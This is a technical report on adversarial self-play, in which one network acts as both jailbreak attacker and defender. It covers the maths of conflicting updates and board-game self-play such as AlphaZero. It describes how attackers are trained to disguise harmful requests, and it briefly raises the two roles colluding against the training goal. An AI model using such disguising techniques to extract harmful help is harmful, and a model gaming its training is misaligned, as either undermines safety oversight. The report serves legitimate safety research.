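# Risks and benefits when a single network plays both sides of an adversarial training game

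## One network, two opposing roles

Adversarial training improves a neural network by giving it an opponent, such as an attacker that probes for failures or a rival in a game or an argument. The opponent is often a second network, but sometimes a single network plays both sides. Training then uses the results from both sides to adjust the same weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input.

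*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains language models this way to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. In each round the model receives a plain request, for instance to write a program that deletes government files, and an instruction to rewrite it so that its purpose is harder to recognise. The same model then answers the rewritten request under a different instruction, without seeing the reasoning behind the rewrite. A separate classifier, the judge, labels the answer harmful or harmless. A harmful answer gives the attacking side a reward and the defending side an equal penalty; a harmless answer does the reverse. Half of the original requests are innocent, and the defender loses if it refuses those, because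 otherwise a model could do very well by refusing everything. Training then adjusts the weights on a batch that mixes attacks and answers.

### The game

Attacker and defender are roles: each has its own instruction and its own reward. The game between them is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. If $r(y_A, y_D)$ is the score for attack $y_A$ and answer $y_D$, the defender receives $r$ and the attacker receives $-r$, so both roles pull on one quantity from opposite ends:

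$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two policies, the probabilities with which each role produces each possible text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many rounds. Real training runs are rarely purely zero-sum. Self-RedTeam, for example, also gives both roles a bonus for correctly formatted output. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject the zero-sum form for safety training altogether. They argue that if the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, an attack that reduces the defender to gibberish counts as a win, which makes the attacker's task too easy.

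A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with equal odds. In the jailbreak game, the attacker could not draw more harm out of this defender by writing different attacks, and the defender could not score better against this attacker by answering differently. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) notes that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games. Training a language model can therefore aim for one but cannot be relied on to reach it.

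The definition depends on what happens when one player changes and the other stays fixed. This is awkward to apply to a network that plays both sides because, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, an attacker that shares its weights with the defender cannot adapt without altering the defender too.

Zhang and colleagues define *self-play* as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Some developers use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned through "self-play" against a varied collection of defender models, all training at the same time. The attacker and defenders are distinct models, and OpenAI keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys so that the public can't access its malicious skills.

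### How a score becomes a change in the weights

The judge's score reaches the weights through a *policy gradient*, an update that makes rewarded outputs more likely and punished outputs less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the cycle for language models in general: the model generates completions, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes small steps on the weights. In its simplest form each step is

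$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{role})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the text the model produced. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable. The number $A$ decides whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far.

That number is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an output scored than the average it is compared with. Suppose the defender writes four answers to one attack, three harmless (reward 1) and one harmful (reward −1). The average is 0.5, so each harmless answer has an advantage of 0.5 and the harmful one has an advantage of −1.5, which means the rare failure changes the weights most. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) computes advantages from such groups and also divides them by the spread of the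 rewards, which keeps updates similar in size across prompts.

If one network plays both roles and most attacks fail, comparing each result with a shared average reward makes nearly every attack look bad and nearly every answer look good, whatever their quality. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, therefore keeps a separate running average for each role in each game.

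In the jailbreak example, the network generates the attack and then receives it as input. When the algorithm computes the defender's update, it treats the attack as fixed text and ignores how different weights would have produced a different attack. This is a *stop-gradient*, which holds one use of the network constant while training another. It simplifies the calculation, but if the two roles share weights, the defender's update still changes the weights that will generate the next attack.

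### Telling the network which side it is on

One set of weights can produce two behaviours only if something in the input or the architecture marks the role. Marking the role in this way is called *role conditioning*. Self-RedTeam and SPIRAL do it with an instruction in the prompt. The marker can also be a separate output layer for each role or, when the network sees the game as images, an extra channel that is all black for one type of player and all white for another.

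Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a tag is enough in principle. Attach the role label $i$ to every observation $\omega$. The attacker's inputs and the defender's inputs then never coincide, so a single policy can reproduce any pair of separate ones:

$$\pi\big((\omega, i), a\big) = \pi_i(\omega, a)$$

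for every action $a$. In particular it can reproduce the best policy for each role. They also observe that in competitive games, sharing weights with a role tag is the same thing as plain self-play.

The proof shows only that a suitable policy exists in principle, as a large enough lookup table does. A real network has a limited number of weights and learns through small updates, and the proof does not establish whether updates made for one role disrupt the network's behaviour in the other. Most of the dispute about shared weights is about this question.

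### Degrees of sharing

Between one network and two strangers there are several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | What training changes | What the roles still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| The same live weights for both roles | One set of weights, from both roles' results | Everything except instruction and reward; any change reaches both at once |
| Live weights against a frozen earlier copy | The live weights only | Everything learned up to the moment of copying |
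| A frozen base with one adapter per role | Two small additions to the base | The whole base model, with its knowledge and its gaps |
| Two models fine-tuned from the same base | Two full sets of weights | Starting weights and original training data; they drift apart from there |
| Two unrelated models | Two full sets of weights | The game itself, and any overlap in training data |

Self-RedTeam and SPIRAL are in the top row. The adapters in the third row are small trainable additions to a frozen model, usually LoRA adapters. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues give the attacker and defender one adapter each. Their largest adapter adds about 250 million weights to a model of 14 billion, so the two roles share nearly all their weights. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the same design for attacks that split a harmful request into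 innocent-looking pieces over several turns. The fourth row includes Paulus and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the attacker and defender both start from that model but share no weights during training.

The rows do not form a perfect scale, because a frozen copy made one step ago is nearly identical to the live network, while one from early in training may play quite differently.

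### Where the arrangement appears

The classic setting is board and video games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by playing against itself. In image generation, a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In safety training, a red team attacks and a blue team defends, as in the jailbreak example. In debate, the subject of OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two agents argue and a human judge decides which one won. In self-criticism, a model drafts an answer and then looks for faults in it. *AI safety via debate* also mentions asking "the AI (or a separate AI)" to point out flaws in a proposed action. Much of this report is about whether it matters if the critic is the same AI or a separate one.

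The two roles are much more alike in some of these settings than in others. A game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and swapping the players only swaps the payoffs. Chess is close to symmetric because the players differ only in who moves first, so a network that learns to play White well has learned most of what it needs to play Black. Writing a jailbreak and responding to one require different kinds of text and opposite dispositions towards harm, so a single network's success at chess is weak evidence that the same approach will work for red-teaming.

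### What sharing might gain and what it might cost

Using one network for both roles has three commonly cited benefits. The most obvious is that it saves memory, because an optimiser typically stores several numbers for every weight during training, and a second network of the same size would roughly double the requirement. Another is an evenly matched opponent. In the SPIRAL paper, Liu and colleagues argue that sharing guarantees that a model which improves at one role immediately faces a stronger opponent in the other, so nobody has to arrange a sequence of harder opponents. "Guarantees" is too strong outside near-symmetric games, since the same network can be excellent at defending and poor at attacking. The third benefit is transfer, as practice at writing deceptive requests might help a model recognise them.

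The feared harms are easier to test as questions.

Opposite rewards for the attacker and defender do not by themselves imply opposite changes to the shared weights. The attacker's update changes the probability of an attack, while the defender's changes the probability of an answer, under a different instruction. Wen and colleagues hold that sharing "inevitably leads to gradient conflicts" because the roles impose opposing objectives on the same parameters, but the extent of the conflict needs to be measured.

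*Role leakage* occurs when behaviour learned in one role shows up in the other, and it could happen in either direction. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A model that has learned to refuse might also refuse to attack, which would leave the defender with nothing to train on.

The two roles could end up serving each other instead of the training goal. This kind of *collusion* requires no intention. In an exactly zero-sum game, the two rewards always add up to zero, so the roles cannot increase their total reward by colluding. A bonus given to both roles, such as the one for formatting, makes some increase possible. La Malfa and colleagues also worry about a less obvious failure they call self-consistency, in which the shared model drifts away from attacks it already resists without finding stronger ones,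 and the pressure on the defender fades.

When one network plays both roles, both can miss the same things. If a model has never picked up a certain style of attack, it will neither write such attacks nor learn to withstand them. If the author gives a false date that the critic also believes, the critic will accept it. These *mutual blind spots* don't show up in the score, because a round in which neither role notices an error is scored the same as a round without one.

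These problems would not all disappear at the same row of the table. Separate adapters prevent the two roles' updates from cancelling, because no trainable weight serves both roles. But both roles still rely on the same frozen base, including its errors. Two fully separate models trained from one base could share blind spots for the same reason.

### Sharing weights and adapting to an opponent

A network in self-play differs from an ordinarily trained one in two ways. It uses the same weights for both roles, and it trains against an opponent that changes in response to it, which is called *co-adaptation*. Either can occur without the other. GPT‑Red and its defenders co-adapt but are separate models. A single network could also play both roles without co-adaptation if it learned to attack a fixed defender and to answer a fixed list of attacks.

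Experiments often change the opponent and the weight sharing at the same time. Liu and colleagues compare Self-RedTeam with a model trained only as a defender on a fixed set of attacks. The self-play model faces an opponent that changes during training, and its weights are also updated by training as the attacker. Either could cause a difference in safety, so the comparison shows which method works better in practice but not whether sharing weights helps or hurts.

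Comparisons between Self-RedTeam and rivals with separate weights have the opposite problem, because both sides co-adapt but much else differs. Wen and colleagues use separate models, but they also train the attacker on worked examples beforehand, use a different learning algorithm and judge, and update the roles in turn instead of together. Paulus and colleagues drop the zero-sum reward and have their judge choose between pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately. The adapter experiments in *The Attacker in the Mirror* stay closer to Self-RedTeam, with the same judge model and adapted training code, but they train a small addition to the network instead of the whole network. A closer test in that setup would compare one adapter that serves both roles with a separate adapter for each.

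The effect of co-adaptation is easier to isolate than the effect of sharing weights. Wen and colleagues include a run in which the attacker stays frozen while the defender learns. The two roles have separate weights in both that run and the full method, so the comparison tests the effect of an opponent that keeps learning rather than the effect of sharing. A matching test for sharing would train the same starting model twice, once as a single network and once as two copies that adapt to each other, with the same rewards, judge and requests. Researchers would still have to choose what to hold equal, because two copies have twice as many trainable weights and each learns from only half of the games' outputs.

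## How opposing updates combine in shared weights

Opposing updates to one set of weights can cancel completely or barely interfere, depending on how differently the network can behave in its two roles. The worst case is a small game where the network cannot tell the roles apart. Player 1 chooses a move with probabilities $p$ and player 2 with probabilities $q$. A matrix $A$ lists player 1's payoff for each pair of moves, so player 1 receives $p^\top A q$ on average and player 2 receives $-p^\top A q$.

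If the players have separate strategies, player 1 improves by moving $p$ in the direction $Aq$, which lists the average payoff of each of its moves against player 2. Player 2 improves by moving $q$ in the direction $-A^\top p$. Now suppose both players use the same strategy $p$, and each learns only through its own move, treating the other's as fixed. The two directions add up to

$$Ap - A^\top p = (A - A^\top)\,p$$

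Every square matrix $A$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $(A + A^\top)/2$, which stays the same when rows and columns are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, $(A - A^\top)/2$, which changes sign. Subtracting $A^\top$ from $A$ removes the symmetric part, so only the antisymmetric part affects the updates to a shared strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, the two players' updates add without cancelling. The payoff matrix is antisymmetric, so $A^\top = -A$ and the updates sum to $2Ap$. Suppose the shared strategy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against it, paper earns 0.3 per round on average, while rock loses 0.1 and scissors loses 0.2. These averages are the same for both players, so both updates push towards paper, and the combined update is twice the size of either one.

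Matching pennies is the opposite case. Each player shows heads or tails; player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = A^\top$$

The payoff matrix is symmetric, so the two players' updates sum to zero at every $p$. Suppose the shared strategy shows heads 90% of the time. Player 1 would gain from showing more heads, and player 2 would gain equally from showing more tails, so the strategy never moves. Player 1 wins 82% of rounds, although player 2 could win 90% by always showing tails. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads and tails with equal odds, and training reaches it only if it starts there.

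### What a role label changes

An even simpler game breaks the deadlock. Player 1 picks a number $x$ to make the product $f(x,y) = xy$ large, and player 2 picks $y$ to make it small. Player 1's gradient is $y$ and player 2's is $-x$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because anywhere else at least one player can gain by changing their number.

If both players must use the same number $t$, so that $x = y = t$, the combined push on $t$ is $y - x = 0$. Every value of $t$ is therefore stationary, though only one is an equilibrium.

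Now give each role a small adjustment of its own, so that $x = t + a$ and $y = t + b$, and train all three numbers at once. The shared number $t$ changes at the rate $y - x$, the offset $a$ at the rate $y$ and the offset $b$ at the rate $-x$. Adding these up gives

$$\dot x = 2y - x, \qquad \dot y = y - 2x$$

where the dots mean rates of change under very small training steps. If both roles start at 1, there is still no net push on $t$, but $a$ rises and $b$ falls, so the roles separate immediately. The equilibrium is now the only stationary point.

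Training still doesn't reach the equilibrium, because the pair $(x, y)$ circles it forever along an ellipse on which $x^2 - xy + y^2$ stays constant. Two players with separate numbers would circle it too, since their equations are $\dot x = y$ and $\dot y = -x$. The circling therefore comes from using simultaneous gradient steps on this game, and sharing without a role label caused only the deadlock.

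The same holds for matching pennies and every other matrix game. A policy that can read its role effectively contains two strategies, $p$ for player 1's side and $q$ for player 2's. If a coin toss decides who takes which side, the policy's average payoff against another policy $(\tilde p, \tilde q)$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^\top A\,\tilde q - \tilde p^\top A\,q\big)$$

Swapping the two policies flips the sign of this expression, so the enlarged game is antisymmetric, like rock-paper-scissors, even when $A$ is symmetric. Both roles keep their full training signal.

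This assumes that $p$ and $q$ can change independently. In a neural network both come from the same weights, so it is useful to know how far the two updates overlap. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions. In the $xy$ game, when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, the cosine is −1 without offsets and −0.5 with them. Even with a cosine of −0.5, the game still has the right stationary point.

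### The self-consistency argument

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that a shared network playing attacker and defender gets stuck in a similar way. They define the defender's objective as the average score $J_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(y_A, y_D)]$ and the attacker's as $J_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[-r(y_A, y_D)]$, where one policy $\pi_\theta$ generates both the attack $y_A$ and the answer $y_D$. These objectives are exact negatives of each other for every setting of the weights, so their full gradients would always sum to zero and training would not change the weights.

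The update that the paper analyses is not zero, however:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

This formula is what remains when each role gets credit only for the text it wrote. Self-play training normally works this way, so it is the right formula to study even though it doesn't follow from the definitions. It also has the same structure as the matrix game, where a round with moves $i$ and $j$ contributes $A_{ij}(\nabla \log p_i - \nabla \log p_j)$.

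In La Malfa and colleagues' analysis, the update's effect depends on the sign of the reward $r$. If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. They call this drift away from resisted attacks self-consistency. If the jailbreak succeeds, $r$ is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They argue that these two changes conflict in the shared weights and leave both roles in a "stagnant middle ground".

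In both cases, the updates would have the same signs if the two sides used separate networks. An attacker with its own network would also learn to make failed attacks less likely. Because its probabilities must add up to one, this makes others more likely, which is how it finds attacks that work. After a successful jailbreak, a good training method should reinforce the attack and suppress the harmful answer, as the formula describes. These changes conflict only if the shared weights cannot accommodate both.

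The paper also gives a first-order approximation, in which a small step that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. Under the paper's definitions, that product is always $-\lVert\nabla_\theta J_D\rVert^2$, so the attacker loses exactly what the defender gains. The same is true when separate networks play a zero-sum game, so the approximation does not reveal a problem with sharing.

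What decides the matter is the role prompts, and the derivation leaves them out. A footnote drops the original request and the two role instructions "without loss of generality". With the request $s$ and Self-RedTeam's instructions $I_A$ and $I_D$ restored, the attack and the answer come from two different distributions:

$$\pi_\theta(y_A \mid s, I_A) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A, I_D)$$

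Omitting the instructions makes the situation look more like $x = y = t$ than it is. With the instructions, the network can, to some extent, change one behaviour without reversing the change in the other, as in the version with offsets. The argument therefore shows that a collision is possible, but not how large it is.

The shared-weight models that Liu and colleagues trained with Self-RedTeam became harder to jailbreak, so training does not completely stagnate in practice. La Malfa and colleagues obtained stronger attackers by giving each role its own adapter, but adapters also restrict training to a small part of the network, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to less cancellation between the two roles' updates.

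*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another attacker and defender with shared weights and presents the same double pull as a strength. It argues that maximising both rewards at once forces the model into a "sophisticated equilibrium" of creative attacks and robust defence. That doesn't follow from the double pull either, since a network playing matching pennies against itself is also pulled both ways and learns nothing.

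The method in that paper also includes an adjustable weight for balancing the two roles' rewards. Unequal weights would break the deadlock in matching pennies, driving the shared strategy to equal odds if player 2's reward had more weight, or towards always showing the same face if player 1's did.

La Malfa and colleagues prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that when the attacker and defender have separate adapters, a small enough defender step improves the defender's score against the current attacker. They add that the proof does not imply that training converges or that the resulting model is safe. Even with separate adapters, the attacker influences what the defender learns, because it writes the attacks the defender trains on.

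### Scoring one output for both sides

In one design, the cancellation is exact even in a large language model. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, train models to solve unfamiliar payoff matrices. The model reads a matrix and proposes two strategies in a single response, one for the player who chooses a row and one for the player who chooses a column. They considered training it by self-play with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

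In the version their theorem covers, which they call "role-merged", each response $i$ gets the score $r_i$ as the row player and $-r_i$ as the column player. All the scores go into one group. For every score the group also contains its negative, so the average is exactly zero. The algorithm then divides by the group's spread, $\sigma$, which gives the response two advantages, $r_i/\sigma$ and $-r_i/\sigma$. Both multiply the gradient of the same text:

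$$\frac{r_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) \;-\; \frac{r_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) = 0$$

For example, two responses with row scores of 0.6 and −0.2 give a group containing 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The better response has an advantage of 1.34 as the row player and −1.34 as the column player, so the two updates to its probability cancel. This happens in every batch, whatever the payoffs. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, that penalty can still move the weights, but it carries no information about good play.

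Nie and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to self-play with separate copies of the policy or with asymmetric groups. However, the cancellation comes from giving one piece of text two opposite scores, not from merging the row and column scores into one group. If the algorithm put the row scores in one group and the column scores in another, the column average would be the negative of the row average, and each response would still have two equal and opposite advantages. The same would happen with no averaging.

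Self-RedTeam avoids this because it gives opposite scores to different texts, which have different gradients. Even if both roles produced the same words, their different instructions would generally give those words different gradients.

Nie and colleagues avoid opposing scores by giving a single reward to a response that proposes a strategy for each player. The reward is higher the less either player could gain by deviating from its strategy, so both strategies are trained toward the same goal.

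### Separate averages for each role

Comparing both roles' rewards with a common average causes a milder problem. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed and each role gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The attacker's average reward is then −0.8 and the defender's is +0.8, but the average over both is 0.

With the common average, every failed attack has an advantage of −1 and every safe answer has one of +1. With separate averages, a failed attack has an advantage of −0.2 and a successful one has +1.8. For the defender, a safe answer has +0.2 and a harmful one has −1.8. Successful attacks and harmful answers are rare but informative, and each now has nine times the weight of a failed attack or a safe answer.

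*Stratagem* (2026) gives the formula by which SPIRAL updates its running average $b_{G,p}$ for game $G$ and role $p$ when that role receives a reward $R_p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p$$

The constant $\alpha$ is typically 0.99, so the average mostly reflects roughly the last hundred games. In Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL experiments, the roles' averages can differ because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, or because players in the small poker game hold different information.

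Using a common average as the baseline does not, strictly speaking, bias the gradient, although both *Stratagem* and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same method for social language games, say it does. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. *GameSmith* (2026) makes this point about its own baseline, which combines an average for each seat with a fixed estimate of how good the current position is. A poor baseline does add noise. In the jailbreak example, switching from the common average to separate ones cuts the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.36.

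Separate averages therefore cannot fix the cancellation in matching pennies, because they don't change the expected update, which is zero in that game. They help when noise obscures a useful signal.

Self-RedTeam goes slightly further by subtracting each role's average advantage and dividing by that role's own spread. This also controls the relative size of the two roles' updates, which matters when extra rewards, such as the attacker's bonus for preserving a request's original intent, make one role's scores vary more. Liu and colleagues report finding this step "critical" for training one model on opposite rewards.

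An experiment in *MARSHAL* (2025), another self-play method for language models, supports the explanation based on unequal averages. Removing per-player normalisation hurt models trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, where the players' typical returns differ. It had only a mild effect on a model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the players' returns are similar.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) dealt with unstable updates differently in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. Their models play a word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word without realising it, while the defender tries to guess the word. A frozen copy of the model plays both sides under different prompts, and each role then learns only from its own utterances. The researchers found that negative advantages could destabilise training and damage the model's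 general language ability, so they trained each role only on games it won.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, only the winning role learns from each game. With no ties, each role's expected update still points in the same direction as it would with rewards of +1 and −1, so the two roles' updates can still conflict in the shared weights. The direction is unchanged because the 0/1 scheme is the same as adding 1 to every +1 or −1 reward and halving the result, and the added constant averages out. The benefit more likely comes from never training the model to lower the probability of text, since a language model can do that in many damaging ways.

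### The size of the conflict in a language model

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues measured the conflict directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, using 250 harmful goals and 250 benign prompts. For each conversation, they calculated the updates that training would make for the attacker and for the defender, then took the cosine between them. In the main test, the original model played both roles, and both gradients applied to the same 1.28 billion weights.

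On malicious prompts the mean cosine was −0.00998, about three times the typical size for two unrelated directions in so large a space. It was negative in 66% of conversations, against the 50% expected by chance. Several variations help to explain the figure:

| Gradients compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Original model in both roles, malicious prompts | −0.00998 |
| Original model in both roles, benign prompts | −0.00663 |
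| Attacker and defender from different conversations, malicious prompts | +0.00095 |
| Original model, malicious prompts, reward from the final verdict only | −0.05685 |
| Original model, rewards removed | +0.05935 |
| Trained adapters in both roles, gradients taken on the shared base, malicious prompts | −0.00505 |
| Separate adapters, each in its own weights, malicious prompts | −0.00012 |

With the rewards removed, each update made the model more likely to repeat the text it had written in that role. The two updates were slightly aligned, with a cosine of about +0.059, presumably because both roles were writing about the same subject. Giving the two texts opposite rewards changed the cosine to about −0.057. The opposing rewards therefore seem to create the conflict by reversing the sign of a small overlap in how the network produces the two texts.

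The actual training run used a more detailed reward. After each turn, a judge scored the conversation's progress towards the harmful goal, and the attacker gained or lost reward according to the change in that score. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that spreading credit over the turns makes the two updates less closely related. The change in reward reduced the measured conflict almost sixfold, so any figure for conflict should be reported with the reward used.

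The conflict on benign prompts may partly reflect the choice of baseline. La Malfa and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's reward of −1 on every benign prompt, whatever the defender does. This constant penalty doesn't distinguish better attacks from worse ones, and subtracting the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt would remove it. In the measurement, rewards were compared across the batch, so the penalty remained.

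### How much a cosine of −0.01 matters

To see what these values mean for learning, let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the attacker's and defender's gradients, with cosine $c$, and suppose they are equally long. Applying both updates improves the attacker's score against a frozen copy of the defender by an amount proportional to

$$g_A \cdot (g_A + g_D) = \lVert g_A \rVert^2\,(1 + c)$$

A cosine of −1 between the two roles' updates eliminates all progress, as in matching pennies. At −0.00998, each role keeps about 99% of the progress it would have made without interference, and at −0.057 it keeps about 94%. The updates are almost at right angles in both cases. The paper's p-value of around $5 \times 10^{-12}$ on malicious prompts shows that the average cosine is reliably below zero, but the effect can still be tiny.

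La Malfa and colleagues also report that adding the two updates loses 0.9% of their combined squared length, averaged over episodes. They give this figure with the results for malicious prompts but do not say whether the average includes benign ones. Including them would make little difference, since gradients of equal length would lose about 1.0% on malicious prompts and 0.8% on all prompts.

The conflict can be stronger in some parts of the network than it is on average. In one component of the model's linear-attention layers, which controls how the model updates its running memory of the text, the cosine reached −0.034. In another part of the attention mechanism, it was only −0.0024. If such differences are typical, giving each role its own copy of a few components might remove much of the conflict while adding few parameters, though this measurement is not a test of that.

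Real training also adds up the gradients from many conversations before changing the weights. A batch of 250 conversations has 250 pairs of attacker and defender gradients from the same conversation and 62,250 pairs from different ones. If gradients from different conversations were completely unrelated, the batch would keep the same 1% conflict. Their measured cosine was +0.00095. If that were the true value and the gradients were equally long, the pairs from different conversations would outweigh the conflict in any batch of more than about a dozen conversations. But the true cosine could be negative, because the margin of error for the main result was about ±0.003.

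The most important limit of this experiment is that the shared model was never trained. The main figures describe the original Qwen model before any self-play, and the only training runs used separate adapters. Training might separate the roles further within a shared network, or it might make attack and defence rely on more of the same weights. With the trained adapters, gradients on the shared base conflicted about half as much for malicious prompts and slightly more for benign ones. This is only a hint, because the adapters learned separately and never had to share the weights in which conflict would build up. A smaller network might also have less capacity to separate the roles, as might an image encoder that serves both a generator and a discriminator.

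## Self-play in board and video games

Single networks have played both sides of board games at a high level since the early 1990s. Sharing a network between the two players is easy in board games, partly because their roles are nearly identical and partly because the usual training methods produce few conflicting weight updates.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early example of self-play. TD-Gammon's network takes a backgammon position and estimates each player's chances of a normal win and of a gammon, a win worth double. On each turn, the program scores every legal move and picks the one with the best expected result for the player to move. Training shifts each estimate towards the next one in the game, and the last estimate towards the actual result.

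The two players have opposite goals but use the same forecast, which is equally accurate for both. Their conflict affects which move the program picks, but not the direction in which training changes the weights.

After 200,000 games against itself, a version of Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon given only the raw board position roughly matched his previous program, which was trained on expert games. Later versions added hand-designed features and a short lookahead. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

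### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero play both colours

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that outputs move probabilities $p$ and a forecast $v$ of the result for the player whose turn it is. The same weights play both Black and White because the program always presents the board from that player's side, as "my stones" and "the opponent's stones".

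Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations. The search tries promising moves more often, and the share of tries that each move receives gives a second list of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually better than $p$. The program plays from $\pi$. At the end of the game it labels every position with $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then reduces

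$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \pi^\top \log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the weights small.

If Black wins, positions with Black to move get the label +1 and positions with White to move get −1. The network can fit all these labels because the opposite labels belong to different inputs and both are correct. The second term doesn't depend on who won. Its target is whatever the search recommended, so even the loser's moves are training examples.

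Self-RedTeam and SPIRAL use policy gradients that make the losing side's outputs less likely, which AlphaGo Zero's training does not do. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore weak evidence that one network can learn from opposing policy gradients.

Using a single network also helps when the rules are nearly the same for both sides. The rules of Go treat both colours alike except for komi, the points White receives for moving second. Separate networks for Black and White would each have to learn the same skills from half the positions.

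The rules of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are less uniform than those of Go. Pawns move only forward, for example, and castling in chess differs between kingside and queenside. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which orients the board to the player whose turn it is, so that player's pawns always advance in the same direction. An extra input gives the player's colour, so the network can treat White and Black differently when necessary.

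After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish and eight of its 100 shogi games against Elmo, both champion programs of the time.

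AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in whether the network that plays the training games is always the latest one. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of a 400-game match. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played with the latest weights. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so dropping the check did no obvious harm, although the programs differed in other ways too.

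In an experiment from the AlphaGo Zero paper, combining the move-choosing and forecasting networks into one raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to faster computation but mainly to the network having to learn a common representation for both tasks. Both designs used the same networks for Black and White, so the experiment doesn't show how separate networks for each colour would have performed.

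### What plain self-play misses

A network that trains only against its current self can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, training pushes a shared strategy that favours rock towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is no harder to exploit. This cycling isn't caused by the two sides' updates cancelling out, and it can happen with separate networks too.

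Forgetting is a related problem. In rock-paper-scissors, once both sides stop playing rock, training no longer rewards the network for countering it, and later updates may erase that ability.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or catastrophic forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. They base this on Elo ratings from games between different players. These ratings measure average strength, so they may not reveal a weakness that none of those players exploits.

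Third, self-play may never reach some important positions. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, warn that a learner can keep playing the same kinds of games and remain vulnerable in other kinds. They trained a small backgammon network by a deliberately crude method. The network played a slightly altered copy of itself, and if the copy won, the network's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's.

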